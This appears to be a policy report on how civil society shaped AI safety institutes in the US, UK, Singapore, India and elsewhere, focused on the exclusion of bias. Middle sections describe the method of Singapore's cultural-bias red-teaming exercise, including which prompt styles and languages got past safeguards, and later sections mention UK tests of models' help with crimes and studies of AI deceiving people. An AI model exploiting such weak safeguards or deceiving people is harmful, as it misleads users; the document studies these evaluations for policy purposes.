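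CDT and Data & Society (2024) objected to this exclusion. Data & Society is a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, and both organisations belonged to the consortium. They gave three main reasons:

1. People can misuse a model in order to discriminate. Researchers had got a model to respond to a request for a video game that rewards violence against minorities.
2. Harms within the scope fall unevenly. Fake intimate images mostly target women and LGBTQ+ people, so a developer needs to understand that abuse in order to prevent it.
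3. A safeguard can itself discriminate. Automated filters for training data often remove images of LGBTQ+ people disproportionately, and a tool for detecting abusive images might fail the same people.

The two organisations wanted developers to consult social scientists, advocacy groups and "populations that are likely to be targets of misuse" from the planning stage onwards. They warned that leaving bias out would suggest to developers that harm to marginalised groups mattered less.

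The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), another consortium member, described bias in the institute's own terms, as a security weakness. In its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024), EPIC argued that an attacker could disrupt markets by skewing a model used in financial services, and that biased test results could hide a model's dangers from its developer. It also wanted all seven objectives to cover privacy and data breaches.

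EPIC's approach was shrewd, since an institute with a security task can accept a security argument without changing its mandate. But the argument covers bias only where there is an attacker or where bias spoils a safety test. The guidance still doesn't cover a landlord's screening software that turns down applicants from one ethnic group without anyone intending it.

Industry groups also commented, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) and SIIA, a trade association for software companies. SIIA asked the institute to label practices "aspirational" where nobody yet had a reliable method. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and non-profits that promotes open AI development, sent a detailed response. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, asked for a way to report incidents after a model's release (*Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation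 Models*, 2024). Schuett, Williams and colleagues commented for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research non-profit in Oxford (*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*).

### Second draft, January 2025

The institute published the second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) on 15 January, five days before President Trump took office. It had received comments from more than 70 experts in industry, academia and civil society, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. NIST listed the main changes by theme without matching them to particular comments, so the table sets some of the requests beside the new text.

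| Request on the first draft | Made by | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Include bias and discrimination | CDT and Data & Society; EPIC | Not adopted |
| Consult advocacy groups and likely targets of misuse | CDT and Data & Society | Advice on describing threats mentions "real data, case studies, or expert opinions" |
| Help companies that build on a model to understand its risks | CDT and Data & Society | New section on the roles of eight kinds of actor besides the original developer |
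| Extend the objective on model theft to data breaches | EPIC | Extended to any unauthorised access to the model, but not to personal data |
| Add a way to report incidents | Center for Data Innovation | Notes that the public can report misuse to the police, incident databases and companies |
| Admit where methods are weak | SIIA | New footnote concedes that current science may not allow developers to achieve some objectives fully |

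The new section on other actors seems the most likely of the changes to have come from civil society. In its comments on the second draft, CDT (2025) welcomed this section and the fuller advice on weighing a model's benefits against its risks, and wrote that the institute had taken up several of CDT's themes. Other groups may also deserve some credit. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, praised the same section in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) and found several changes in line with its own earlier feedback. The AI Alliance announced that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations, which fits the new material on open models, whose weights anyone can download.

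The institute was much more receptive to advice on how to manage misuse than to requests for a wider scope. In the first draft it had listed bias, discrimination and hallucination as risks it left out, but in the second it said only that the document did not cover "all important risks from foundation models". It kept the references to other guidance, but a developer could now read the section on scope without learning that the institute considered bias important. In July the institute had also included civil society organisations among the parties with an important role in managing misuse, but they were not among the eight kinds of actor in the January draft.

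The institute also gave security more weight. It added long appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks, and named "national security" alongside public safety in the document's stated purpose. It cited an October 2024 national security memorandum in which the Biden administration had told the institute to issue such guidance. The document's shift towards security therefore began before the change of government.

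Nobody could appeal against the decision on bias, but the critics could comment again in a second round, which ran until 15 March 2025. Most of the known contributions suggested improvements to the guidance within its existing scope. They came from organisations such as the Institute for Security and Technology, in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and CDT. CDT asked for independent experts, including social scientists, at every stage, and for ways of monitoring misuse that would protect users' privacy. These requests overlapped with ones that CDT and EPIC had made in the first round.

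CDT softened its position on the guidance's exclusion of bias. In September it had called the exclusion "a significant failure". In March it accepted that one document could not cover every risk, and asked only that developers not treat the limited scope as a reason to neglect the others. By then President Trump had revoked the executive order under which the institute was writing the guidance.

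## Institutes in Asia, Canada, Australia, France and Africa, 2024 to 2026

Most governments that followed Britain and the United States gave the work to existing organisations. By November 2025 there were six further institutes, in Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025). India's inclusion is debatable, because in October 2026 an official there still spoke of formally constituting the institute as a future step.

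The missions of some of these bodies mention social impact, local languages or inclusion. India's wording is the most inclusive, but Singapore went further in letting outsiders decide what to test.

### New work for existing organisations

South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory. Its legal basis is unusually firm because the country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for such an institute under the science minister. In early 2025, France linked several existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency, without creating a new legal entity. It put the prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry in charge of them.

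China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is also a group of existing universities, laboratories and state research bodies. It introduced itself abroad in February 2025. In November 2025, Australia announced that its industry department would house an institute. Kenya has belonged to the Network from the start and has announced plans for its own institute, according to *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*, an overview by the digital policy observatory Digital Watch.

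South Korea's telecommunications laboratory deals with manufacturers, and France's defence secretariat deals with security agencies. Neither has much reason to meet people affected by AI, such as couriers whose shifts an algorithm has cut.

The table compares four of the institutes. It draws on Digital Watch for the first three, as they stood in late 2024, and on IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI programme, for the fourth.

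| | Host | Basis | Stated mission | Fairness or inclusion | Way in for civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Agency under the economy ministry | Government decision, 2024 | Study ways of evaluating AI, develop standards, connect industry and researchers | Scope includes "social impact" | Collaboration; no known reserved seat |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | Government designation of an existing centre, 2024 | Fill gaps in the science of AI safety | Not among its main tasks, though another agency tests for cultural bias | Invitations to that agency's exercises |
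| Canada | Industry ministry, with two research organisations | Government programme, 2024 | Research the risks of AI and help write guidance | Not among its main tasks | Research projects, through an investigator |
| India | Electronics and IT ministry | Programme approved by the cabinet, 2024 | Make AI "safe, secure, inclusive, and trustworthy" | Yes, with social and linguistic diversity | Partnership, for organisations with AI expertise |

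Japan's institute brought in outsiders, but they came from companies. Akiko Murakami, the executive director, told a Stanford symposium in 2024 that many members, including some leaders, worked there part-time and kept their jobs in industry. The arrangement was meant to keep the institute in touch with practice. A trade union or a disability organisation could second someone on the same terms, although the government would probably need to pay the salary.

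In *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, Kore and Dhawan describe institute leadership teams made up mostly of people with backgrounds in computer science and AI, possibly at the expense of social scientists, ethicists and regional experts. They also report that some civil society organisations want formal representation in the institutes' governance. Others want the institutes to publish their test methods where possible so that outsiders can check them.

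Canada's AI safety institute, which started in November 2024 with C$50 million, lets researchers set part of its agenda. The government directs some projects, and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which funds researchers across many universities, runs a programme in which investigators lead the work. A community worried about an AI system might therefore get it studied without persuading a minister, as long as a researcher took an interest.

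That researcher would frame the problem, and CIFAR would decide whether to fund the work. The people affected would have no say in either unless someone gave them one. Still, a grant pays for the work, whereas NIST could not pay its consortium members.

### Singapore's test for cultural bias

In late 2024 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the digital economy, asked people from nine Asian countries which biases mattered most to them, and then had them test AI models for those biases. Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) presents the exercise as support for the Network's testing, but the institute did not run it. IMDA already counted digital inclusion among its duties, so it could work on bias without a change of mandate.

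IMDA's partner was Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that develops ways of testing AI for its effects on society. The two organisations set out their method and results in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). They started from the premise that most tests for bias concern North America and Western Europe, so a model might recognise an American stereotype but repeat an Indonesian one.

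Partner institutes in China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam helped find 54 experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. The experts met online in October to define what they would test for. IMDA asked them for at least ten examples of bias, in English and their own languages, across nine categories. It based the discussion on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) about social biases in the United States. The participants then voted on which categories caused the most concern in their countries.

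The votes changed the test. Indian participants ranked caste first, though it was not among the nine categories. South Koreans added physical appearance because of their country's strict beauty standards. Vietnamese participants pointed out that age bias often works against the young in Vietnam, where people respect their elders more. Gender, geography and socio-economic status each ranked in the top three in five of the nine countries.

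IMDA and Humane Intelligence settled on four shared categories of bias: gender, geography or national identity, race or religion, and socio-economic status. They added a fifth for biases specific to one country, which allowed them to include caste.

The 54 experts came to Singapore in November to test four models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya and SEA-LION, which AI Singapore developed for the region. Each country's team received three of the models under code names. The testers had to write as ordinary users would, without trying to trick the model, and could exchange at most three messages with it per attempt. They earned points for every biased answer, with a bonus for covering more categories. Trained annotators checked the answers the testers flagged. An online round followed in December.

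| | Singapore, November 2024 | Online, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 54 | 308 |
| Countries | 9 | 7 |
| Answers that testers flagged | 2,209 | 3,104 |
| Answers that annotators accepted as biased | 1,335 (60%) | 1,887 (61%) |

Of the successful cases, 86.1% took only one message. Flattering questions worked especially well. For example, a model might pick a province when asked which one in South Korea had the prettiest people, though it would probably have been less likely to pick one if asked about the ugliest.

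Prompts in regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the successes and English prompts for 30.6%. This suggests that safeguards are weaker outside English, but it does not mean that the models were twice as biased in other languages. IMDA calls the findings indicative and notes that the testers' command of each language affected the result. The testers also earned points for finding failures, so the totals do not measure how often a model gives a biased answer in normal use.

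In the vote, no country put disability or sexual orientation in its top three, so neither became a shared category. The Indonesian participants had described a prejudice in their society that linked LGBT people with AIDS and immorality, yet they ranked socio-economic status, geography and religion higher. A drawback of voting is that a group can suffer badly from bias and still be outvoted on which bias matters most, particularly if few of its members take part. The fifth category allowed testers to raise such cases but did not require them to.

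According to *Red Teaming for Trust*, a workshop paper on the exercise, the 54 participants represented academic and research institutions. IMDA drew on their "lived experiences" as well as their expertise, and a sociologist may well belong to a group she studies. But research institutes had helped pick the participants, who were not accountable to any community.

On Arnstein's ladder, the workshops came close to partnership because participants' choices shaped the test, but IMDA kept control of the topic. In the next exercise, it switched from bias to data leaks from AI applications, with more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026).

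The first exercise may have a longer effect through its data. IMDA planned to turn the results into benchmarks and was looking for ways to automate the testing, because human testers and annotators are expensive. An automated test would let developers check every new model for the biases found in 2024. It would miss any stereotype that the participants had not thought of or that became common later, unless IMDA consulted people again.

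### India's hub and spokes

IMDA reported that India was considering a similar exercise that would cover more of its regions and languages other than Hindi. This would suit the mission of India's institute, which has taken a long time to start operating.

India joined the ministerial statement at the Seoul summit in May 2024, which Carnegie Endowment (2024) took as a sign of political interest in an institute. Later that year the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) invited industry, academia, civil society organisations and international bodies to a consultation on the institute's scope and operation. These groups could therefore comment before the government had fixed the design, when comments are usually most useful.

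It was less clear how anyone would join the institute. In December 2024 Derek O'Brien, an opposition member of the upper house, asked whether the institute would advise rather than regulate, and whether the government had settled a procedure for selecting its members. Jitin Prasada, a junior minister, answered neither question in his written reply, which appears in MeitY's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). The reply covers India's whole AI programme, including the locations of 27 planned data laboratories, and mentions the consultation.

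The Indian government announced the institute at the end of January 2025. It promised research that used Indian datasets and took account of the country's "social, economic, cultural, and linguistic diversity", according to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025). The announcement named academia, startups, industry and government departments as stakeholders, but not civil society. The omission may not have been an accident, because IndiaAI named the same four groups in its call for partners in May 2025, as did *New India Samachar* (2026), a government magazine, in March 2026.

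The institute has a hub-and-spoke design. The hub belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, a MeitY programme. Each spoke is a partner organisation that sets up a "cell" and does the work the hub assigns. The design suits a country with many languages. A university in Assam, for instance, could test whether a speech system used by local clinics understands Assamese, which a central office in Delhi would struggle to do.

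Universities, research bodies, startups, companies and trusts could all apply to become partners. Many Indian charities are trusts, so the rules did not exclude civil society. But every applicant had to show technical expertise in AI and have the necessary infrastructure. An association of Dalit workers, who face discrimination because of caste, might know how hiring software treats its members but meet neither requirement. Its best chance would have been to apply jointly with a university, and IndiaAI encouraged joint applications.

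Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Safety Institute* argues for a broader set of spokes that would include civil society organisations as well as startups, large companies and universities. It also recommends that the institute advise policymakers on harms specific to India's social and cultural conditions. The institute's official mission covers much of this advisory work, but broadening the spokes would require a role for partners that contribute knowledge of a community instead of computing equipment.

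Research grants have been a more open route than partnership. By December 2024 the IndiaAI Mission had chosen eight projects on responsible AI, and three had bias or fairness in their titles, including one on health care. Another grant went to Civic Data Labs for ParakhAI, a toolkit for participatory auditing, in which people besides the auditors help to examine an algorithm. Tech Observer reported that MeitY received more than 400 proposals for the second round, some from civil society, and that a committee drawn from several sectors shortlisted five. Because only about one proposal in eighty was shortlisted, it is hard for a small organisation to rely on these grants.

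In November 2025 the government published national guidelines on AI. The ministry's most senior civil servant, S. Krishnan, wrote in the foreword to MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) about protecting vulnerable groups and keeping up a dialogue with industry, experts and civil society. JSA (2025), a law firm's summary, shows how the guidelines divide the work:

- A governance group of government agencies sets the direction.
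- A committee of technology and policy experts advises the group.
- The institute does research, tests systems and drafts standards.
- Existing regulators, such as the Reserve Bank of India, enforce the law in their own sectors.

The dialogue that Krishnan described has no fixed place in this structure. In April 2026 MeitY set up the governance group as a body of ministries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology established AI Governance and Economic Group* (2026). An organisation that wanted the institute to test for caste bias would need to persuade officials in that group, the institute's managers or a grant committee. Civil society had more visible access to the preparations for India's AI summit in February 2026. The Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office, listed civil society alongside industry, academia and government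 in the plans for a meeting on safe and trusted AI.

By autumn 2026 it was unclear whether India's institute existed. The government magazine had described it in March as already at work, but on 1 October the Hindustan Times ran an opinion article titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026). Six days later Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, said that 13 projects were in place and that more would follow the institute's "formal constitution", according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). The two grant rounds had funded 13 projects in total, so the programme had probably not grown since the second. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained at the same time that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark.

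The delay has at least left the question of membership open. A wider opportunity to comment may come with a consultation paper on AI regulation. On 8 October the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised to publish it within a month. He wanted it to focus on safety and on leaving no one behind, and said industry should take primary responsibility for tackling the risks (IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026)). By 6 December the paper was late, which the ministry attributed to developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026)).

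### The objection to testing models in isolation

Even a well-chosen group of testers may miss a harm that arises only when somebody puts a model to use. Singapore's participants in 2024 judged what models wrote in a chat window, so they could not see what happens when a bank uses the same model to sort loan applications.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) makes this objection to the British institute, which it treats as a model for other countries. Based on discussions with dozens of specialists in industry, civil society and academia, it concludes that evaluations reveal something about an AI model's capabilities but cannot establish that a product built on it is safe for people.

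Their central argument is a comparison with medicines. Before testing a drug, researchers know who will take it, in what dose and for which illness, so they can weigh its benefits against its side effects. A general-purpose model has no fixed use. It might help a pupil with homework, draft a doctor's notes or advise a caseworker on welfare benefits, and each use brings different risks. Safety also depends on people's behaviour, such as whether the caseworker checks the model's advice or simply accepts it.

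Even small changes to a product can alter a model's behaviour and override its safeguards. A company might therefore give an institute one version to test and sell another, and the published results would then describe a version nobody uses. Developers can also train a model on the test questions, or choose the tests on which it scores well.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's researchers wanted the British institute to work with sector regulators and test products where people use them, starting with Red Box, an AI tool the government was piloting. They also wanted Parliament to give the institute and regulators the power to demand access to models and training data, and to block unsafe releases. They cited press reports that three of the four leading developers had failed to provide the early access the British institute requested. They warned that effective regulation could cost more than £100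 million a year, possibly funded by charges on industry.

The objection is most convincing for discrimination. Whether a lending system treats women fairly depends on the model, but also on the bank's instructions, its records and the staff who handle appeals. The objection is less convincing for some dangerous capabilities. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is dangerous in any product, and it is better to find this out before release. An institute concerned mainly with weapons and cyberattacks therefore has a good reason to test models directly.

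Oliver Ilott, then director of the British institute, agreed at the Stanford symposium in 2024 that AI risks depended heavily on context. He argued that no single body could deal with them all and that creating one would be "like duplicating government itself", according to Digital Watch. He wanted each part of government to handle AI in its own field while the institute concentrated on the most advanced models.

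This division of labour is sensible if the other parts of government can do their share. A housing or employment regulator cannot do so without people who understand AI, and the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the testers to help with that work. The British institute did offer grants of up to £200,000 for research on systemic safety, which covers the wider settings in which people use AI.

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* also described the institute's tests only as measurements of capabilities that may pose risks, and the institute had never offered to certify a model as safe. This answers the charge that it gives false assurance, but it does not help people harmed by systems that nobody has tested in use.

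When the Ada Lovelace Institute published a longer study of evaluations, its associate director, Andrew Strait, called them "worth investing in" but warned policymakers against relying on them alone, as UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI* reported. The study also called for support for independent evaluators.

Singapore has since moved partly towards this position, because its 2026 exercise tested applications instead of models on their own. India could go further under its guidelines. They leave enforcement to sector regulators and ask the institute to supply technical expertise, according to Vikaspedia's *India AI Governance Guidelines*. If a lending app refused someone because of caste, that person would complain to the Reserve Bank, and the institute could give the bank a way to test the app.

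## Britain and the United States narrow their mandates to security, 2025

At the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would no longer work on bias, a change that came two weeks after India announced its inclusive institute. In June the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, also dropped "safety" from the name of the American institute. Both men changed their institute's stated mission by announcement, without a legislative vote.

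### What Britain announced

In the UK government press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the ministry said it wanted the institute to study the risks of chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, partly on ways to stop people making sexual images of children with AI. The institute would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory and draw on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre.

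The release also announced an agreement with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to look for uses of AI in public services and scientific research. A different unit of the ministry was responsible for the agreement, but the ministry was now seeking uses for the products of a company whose models its institute tested.

### Whether bias had ever been a priority

Officials described the change in ways that are hard to reconcile. Kyle said in Munich that the institute's work "won't change", although his ministry had just ruled out one subject and added a team for another. A ministry spokesperson went further, saying that "bias and freedom of speech have never been priorities for the Institute", according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards*. Ten days later, Kyle told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the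 new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on" and that the team's work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination".

Earlier documents contradict the spokesperson. The government's founding paper put biased outputs and systemic discrimination under societal impacts, one of four areas for the first evaluations. Rishi Sunak had said the institute would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme ones, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. A year before the renaming, the AI Safety Institute (2024) published its approach to evaluations. Khub's summary, *AI Safety Institute’s approach to evaluations*, lists societal impacts alongside misuse, autonomous systems and safeguards. The institute also released summaries of two case studies on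 misuse and bias, according to We Count's *AI Safety Institute Approach to Evaluations*.

The ministry's claim that bias had never been a priority is easier to defend if a priority means whatever gets staff and money first. Ian Hogarth, who still chaired the institute, said it had focused on security from the start, and most of the taskforce's early partnerships fit that description. Bias was in the mandate and in some of the published work, but it probably never came close to getting staff and money first. The ministry's wording still mattered, because it implied that the ministry had lost nothing it needed to replace.

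### The programmes that were to handle discrimination

In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was already dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. The challenge supports "socio-technical solutions to bias and discrimination", meaning solutions that take in the people around a system as well as the software. AI assurance means audits and similar checks that a system is trustworthy.

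Both programmes could help an employer or a hospital repair its own system. But nothing in Kyle's description suggests that either one tested the most advanced models or had access to them before release. He gave no budget or results for either, and he didn't say whether they would take over the institute's work on bias. The department was dealing with discrimination elsewhere, as he claimed, but through programmes that did different work from the institute's.

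UK government guidance, published outside the institute, distinguishes intrinsic bias, which a language model absorbs in training, from extrinsic bias, which appears when a model in use performs differently for different groups. A financial regulator can look for extrinsic bias in a bank's lending decisions, but intrinsic bias is in the model itself, which thousands of organisations may build on. The institute was the part of government that developers allowed to examine such models before release, so its narrower mandate probably leaves a gap in testing for intrinsic bias.

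### The objections

In a statement quoted in Mark Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, the Ada Lovelace Institute said it was "deeply concerned" that the government had "explicitly cut out" bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. It accepted that national security was an essential duty and praised fast action on crime. But it objected that the government had promised to tackle a range of other harms through the same body, including effects on inequality and jobs, and might now have no plan for them.

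Governments had commissioned the International AI Safety Report at Bletchley Park. The statement cited its finding that AI systems can amplify social biases and cause discriminatory outcomes. In his letter to Onwurah, Kyle cited the same report's warning that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The report supported both concerns, so it was not a basis for deciding which one the institute should drop.

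Full Fact, a fact-checking charity in London, called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". Its head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, was worried about the data that companies use to train models. He told UKTN that if the government stopped asking about that data, it would leave the decisions to the most powerful internet platforms instead of examining them "in the democratic light of day". His objection was partly about who makes those decisions, which testing models for biased outputs would not have addressed.

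The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation that is critical of the AI industry, objected on other grounds and did not mention bias. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf (2025), welcomed signs that the British institute might investigate the risks of using advanced models in defence, where an adversary could exploit a model's weaknesses or extract sensitive training data. She feared that superficial checks would give such systems official approval before they were ready, and wanted evaluations "insulated from industry partnerships". The ministry had announced its agreement with Anthropic the same day. Khlaaf was in effect asking for a stricter security institute, so restoring bias to the mandate, which would have satisfied the Ada Lovelace Institute, would not have answered her criticism.

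### Whether anyone outside government had a say

There is no sign that the ministry consulted civil society or the public before it changed the mission. Kyle mentioned no consultation in the press release, the letter or the statement to Parliament. Full Fact told UKTN that it would contact the ministry and the institute after the announcement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to have had earlier notice, since the press release quotes him promising to work with the "AI Security Institute", although an official may have edited the quotation to include the new name.

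Kyle told Onwurah that the change matched "public expectations of an organisation like the Institute", but he cited no survey. The Ada Lovelace Institute responded to the announcement by calling the narrower focus "out of step with what the public wants and expects". The two claims are partly compatible, because a person who wants the government to prevent an AI-assisted attack may also want it to check whether hiring software is fair. A poll about only one of these would find support for it.

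The government did promise to consult the public, but on AI legislation. At the end of March, six weeks after the institute began working under its new mission, an MP asked about giving it regulatory powers. The junior minister Feryal Clark answered that ministers were still refining their proposals for legislation on the most powerful AI systems and would consult the public "in due course", according to Parallel Parliament. A rights group might use that consultation to ask for fairness to be written into the law.

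### What survived in the research agenda

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, set out broader plans than the February press release had suggested. Two of the six risk domains it listed, societal resilience and human influence, continued parts of the institute's earlier work on societal impacts.

| Planned evaluations, November 2023 | Nearest match in the 2025 agenda | Change |
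|---|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities | Cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse | Expanded, with a team for crime |
| Loss of control | Autonomous systems | Kept |
| System safety and security | Research on safeguards | Kept |
| Societal impacts: manipulation and psychological effects | Human influence | Kept |
| Societal impacts: wider effects on society | Societal resilience | New line of research |
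| Societal impacts: biased outputs and discrimination | None of the six domains | Dropped as a stated focus |

The institute's planned work on societal resilience came closest to the concerns of affected communities. It wanted to study sectors where people meet AI "in ways that they cannot necessarily control or consent to". The risks it listed included unreliable outputs that endanger health, overreliance on AI, and economic instability caused by changes in the labour market. Besides collecting figures, the institute planned interviews, case studies and field observations. The dissenting guests at Bletchley Park had asked for this kind of research, which covers AI in use as well as in the laboratory.

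Discrimination was not among the examples. If AI cut the pay of every courier in a city, the institute could treat that as a labour market risk, but an algorithm that gave fewer shifts to couriers from one ethnic group would fit the agenda only if a researcher chose to look for discrimination.

The work on human influence mostly used laboratory studies to examine whether AI could persuade or deceive people, build one-sided emotional bonds with them, or steer them without their noticing for commercial or political ends. In one experiment, a player acting as a detective tried to guess another player's gender from a chat, while the other player either told the truth or lied. A chatbot could play either role. One aim was to find out whether some groups are easier for AI to deceive. Research on manipulation could therefore still show that AI harms some groups more than others, even though the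 institute no longer set out to study bias.

The criminal misuse team used a simpler method. The institute worked with other parts of government to write requests for help with crimes, such as hiding embezzlement from a company's auditors, and tested many variations on a range of models. Another model graded each answer as substantial, insubstantial or a refusal. The institute acknowledged that these tests covered only text and only single requests, and that they measured whether a model complied.

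#### Whose input sets the list

In choosing research areas, the institute said it considered which risks could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, which risks the most advanced AI makes especially bad, and which solutions a government-backed body is best placed to deliver. Publishing these criteria met part of what Araujo and colleagues had recommended, because outsiders could now dispute them. However, the institute did not rank the six domains, and it withheld the full scope of its methods and aims because the work was sensitive.

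The institute also wrote that the list might change as it gathered input "from across governments, society and national security". "Society" is the only term here that might cover a trade union or a group of benefit claimants. In the sections on individual domains, the institute repeatedly described a narrower process, in which it might add research topics "through consultation with subject matter experts and informed by government priorities". The partners it named were AI companies, research organisations, academics and security bodies.

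Under its plan for societal resilience, the institute would work with experts inside and outside government to find remedies once it understood the risks. By then it would already have decided which risks to measure. People affected by AI might supply evidence earlier as interviewees, but they would have no say in the questions. The institute also invited potential research collaborators to get in touch, which was the most practical opening for a community organisation with a university partner. It set out no procedure for an organisation to propose a risk and receive a reasoned answer.

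### The American institute loses its order and its name

The American institute's mandate began to change in January 2025, when President Trump took office and revoked the Biden order that the institute existed to carry out. Smith (2025) recounts in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* that a new order later that month called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

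For a time it was unclear whether the institute would survive. In February, NIST staff expected mass dismissals. According to *US AI Safety Institute will be gutted, Axios reports*, sources told Axios that they were preparing for 497 job losses, which they believed would leave the institute "gutted". Fortune (2025) pointed out that cuts on this scale would be hard to reconcile with Lutnick's testimony at his confirmation hearing, where he had praised NIST's scientists for their understanding of AI.

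#### New terms for the consortium

In early March NIST sent members of the institute's consortium a revised version of the research agreement they had signed. Genevieve Smith, relying on reporting by WIRED, writes that NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and told them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* gives a stronger account, in which scientists were instructed to remove every reference to the three terms from their objectives.

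Even on the milder account, the change was large for some members. Groups such as the National Fair Housing Alliance had brought expertise in fairness. They could still do their own research on discrimination, but the agreement no longer included it. The administration also meant something different by "bias". Rights groups had used the word for worse treatment of some people, such as Black tenants or older job applicants, whereas the administration was concerned with a model's political slant.

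NIST returned to the subject of bias in some form in 2026, when it renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and said members would focus on innovation and adoption. FedScoop, which interpreted the new name as a further move away from safety, reported that one of the six new task groups deals with the "bias and limitations of generative tools". That title could cover discrimination, political slant or both. NIST again chose new members on a first-come, first-served basis from organisations with relevant technical capabilities, so a tenants' association faced the same obstacles as in 2023.

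#### "Industry's primary point of contact"

In June 2025, Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that these would no longer limit innovators. The statement also made the centre "industry's primary point of contact" in the federal government, a role it still has.

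The centre's evaluations were to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Discrimination by software is also demonstrable, since researchers can measure it, but the department did not list it as an example. The centre would evaluate AI systems from rival countries, including for backdoors and foreign influence, and track how widely other countries' systems were spreading. It also had two openly political tasks: to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and to help secure American dominance of international AI standards.

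The department attributed the change to the president's direction and mentioned no consultation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns on AI policy, had reason to fear something worse after February. Brad Carson, the non-profit's president, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He wanted Congress to give the centre enough resources and authority. The June announcement preserved most of what mattered to an organisation concerned chiefly with the dangers of advanced models, but a civil rights group in the consortium would have found nothing on its subject in the announcement's list.

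### NIST's risk framework

Like Kyle, the American institute had referred concerns about discrimination elsewhere. Its 2024 guidance on misuse directed developers to other documents on bias, including NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The wording of that framework therefore mattered more to a job applicant worried about discrimination than the institute's name did.

NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* is voluntary advice for any organisation that builds or uses AI. Its characteristics of a trustworthy system include safety, security, transparency and being "fair with their harmful biases managed". The advice is divided into four functions, govern, map, measure and manage, each containing more specific tasks. One task, Measure 2.11, covers evaluating a system for bias and fairness. NIST had written the framework unusually openly. Before publishing it in January 2023, the agency issued a request for information,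 took public comments on several drafts and held workshops, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*.

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. The instruction did not mention fairness or harmful bias by name. NIST could therefore follow it narrowly, by deleting only the listed terms, or broadly, by also removing the tasks people associate with them.

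Deleting Measure 2.11 would have a much larger effect in practice than deleting a sentence that recommends a diverse team. Suppose a company uses the framework to check software that ranks job applicants. The company would still find the advice to compare results for men and women if NIST deleted only the sentence about the team. Without Measure 2.11, a manager who wanted to skip the comparison could point out that the government no longer recommended it. Laws against employment discrimination would still apply, but an applicant would find it harder to learn that the software had treated her unfairly.

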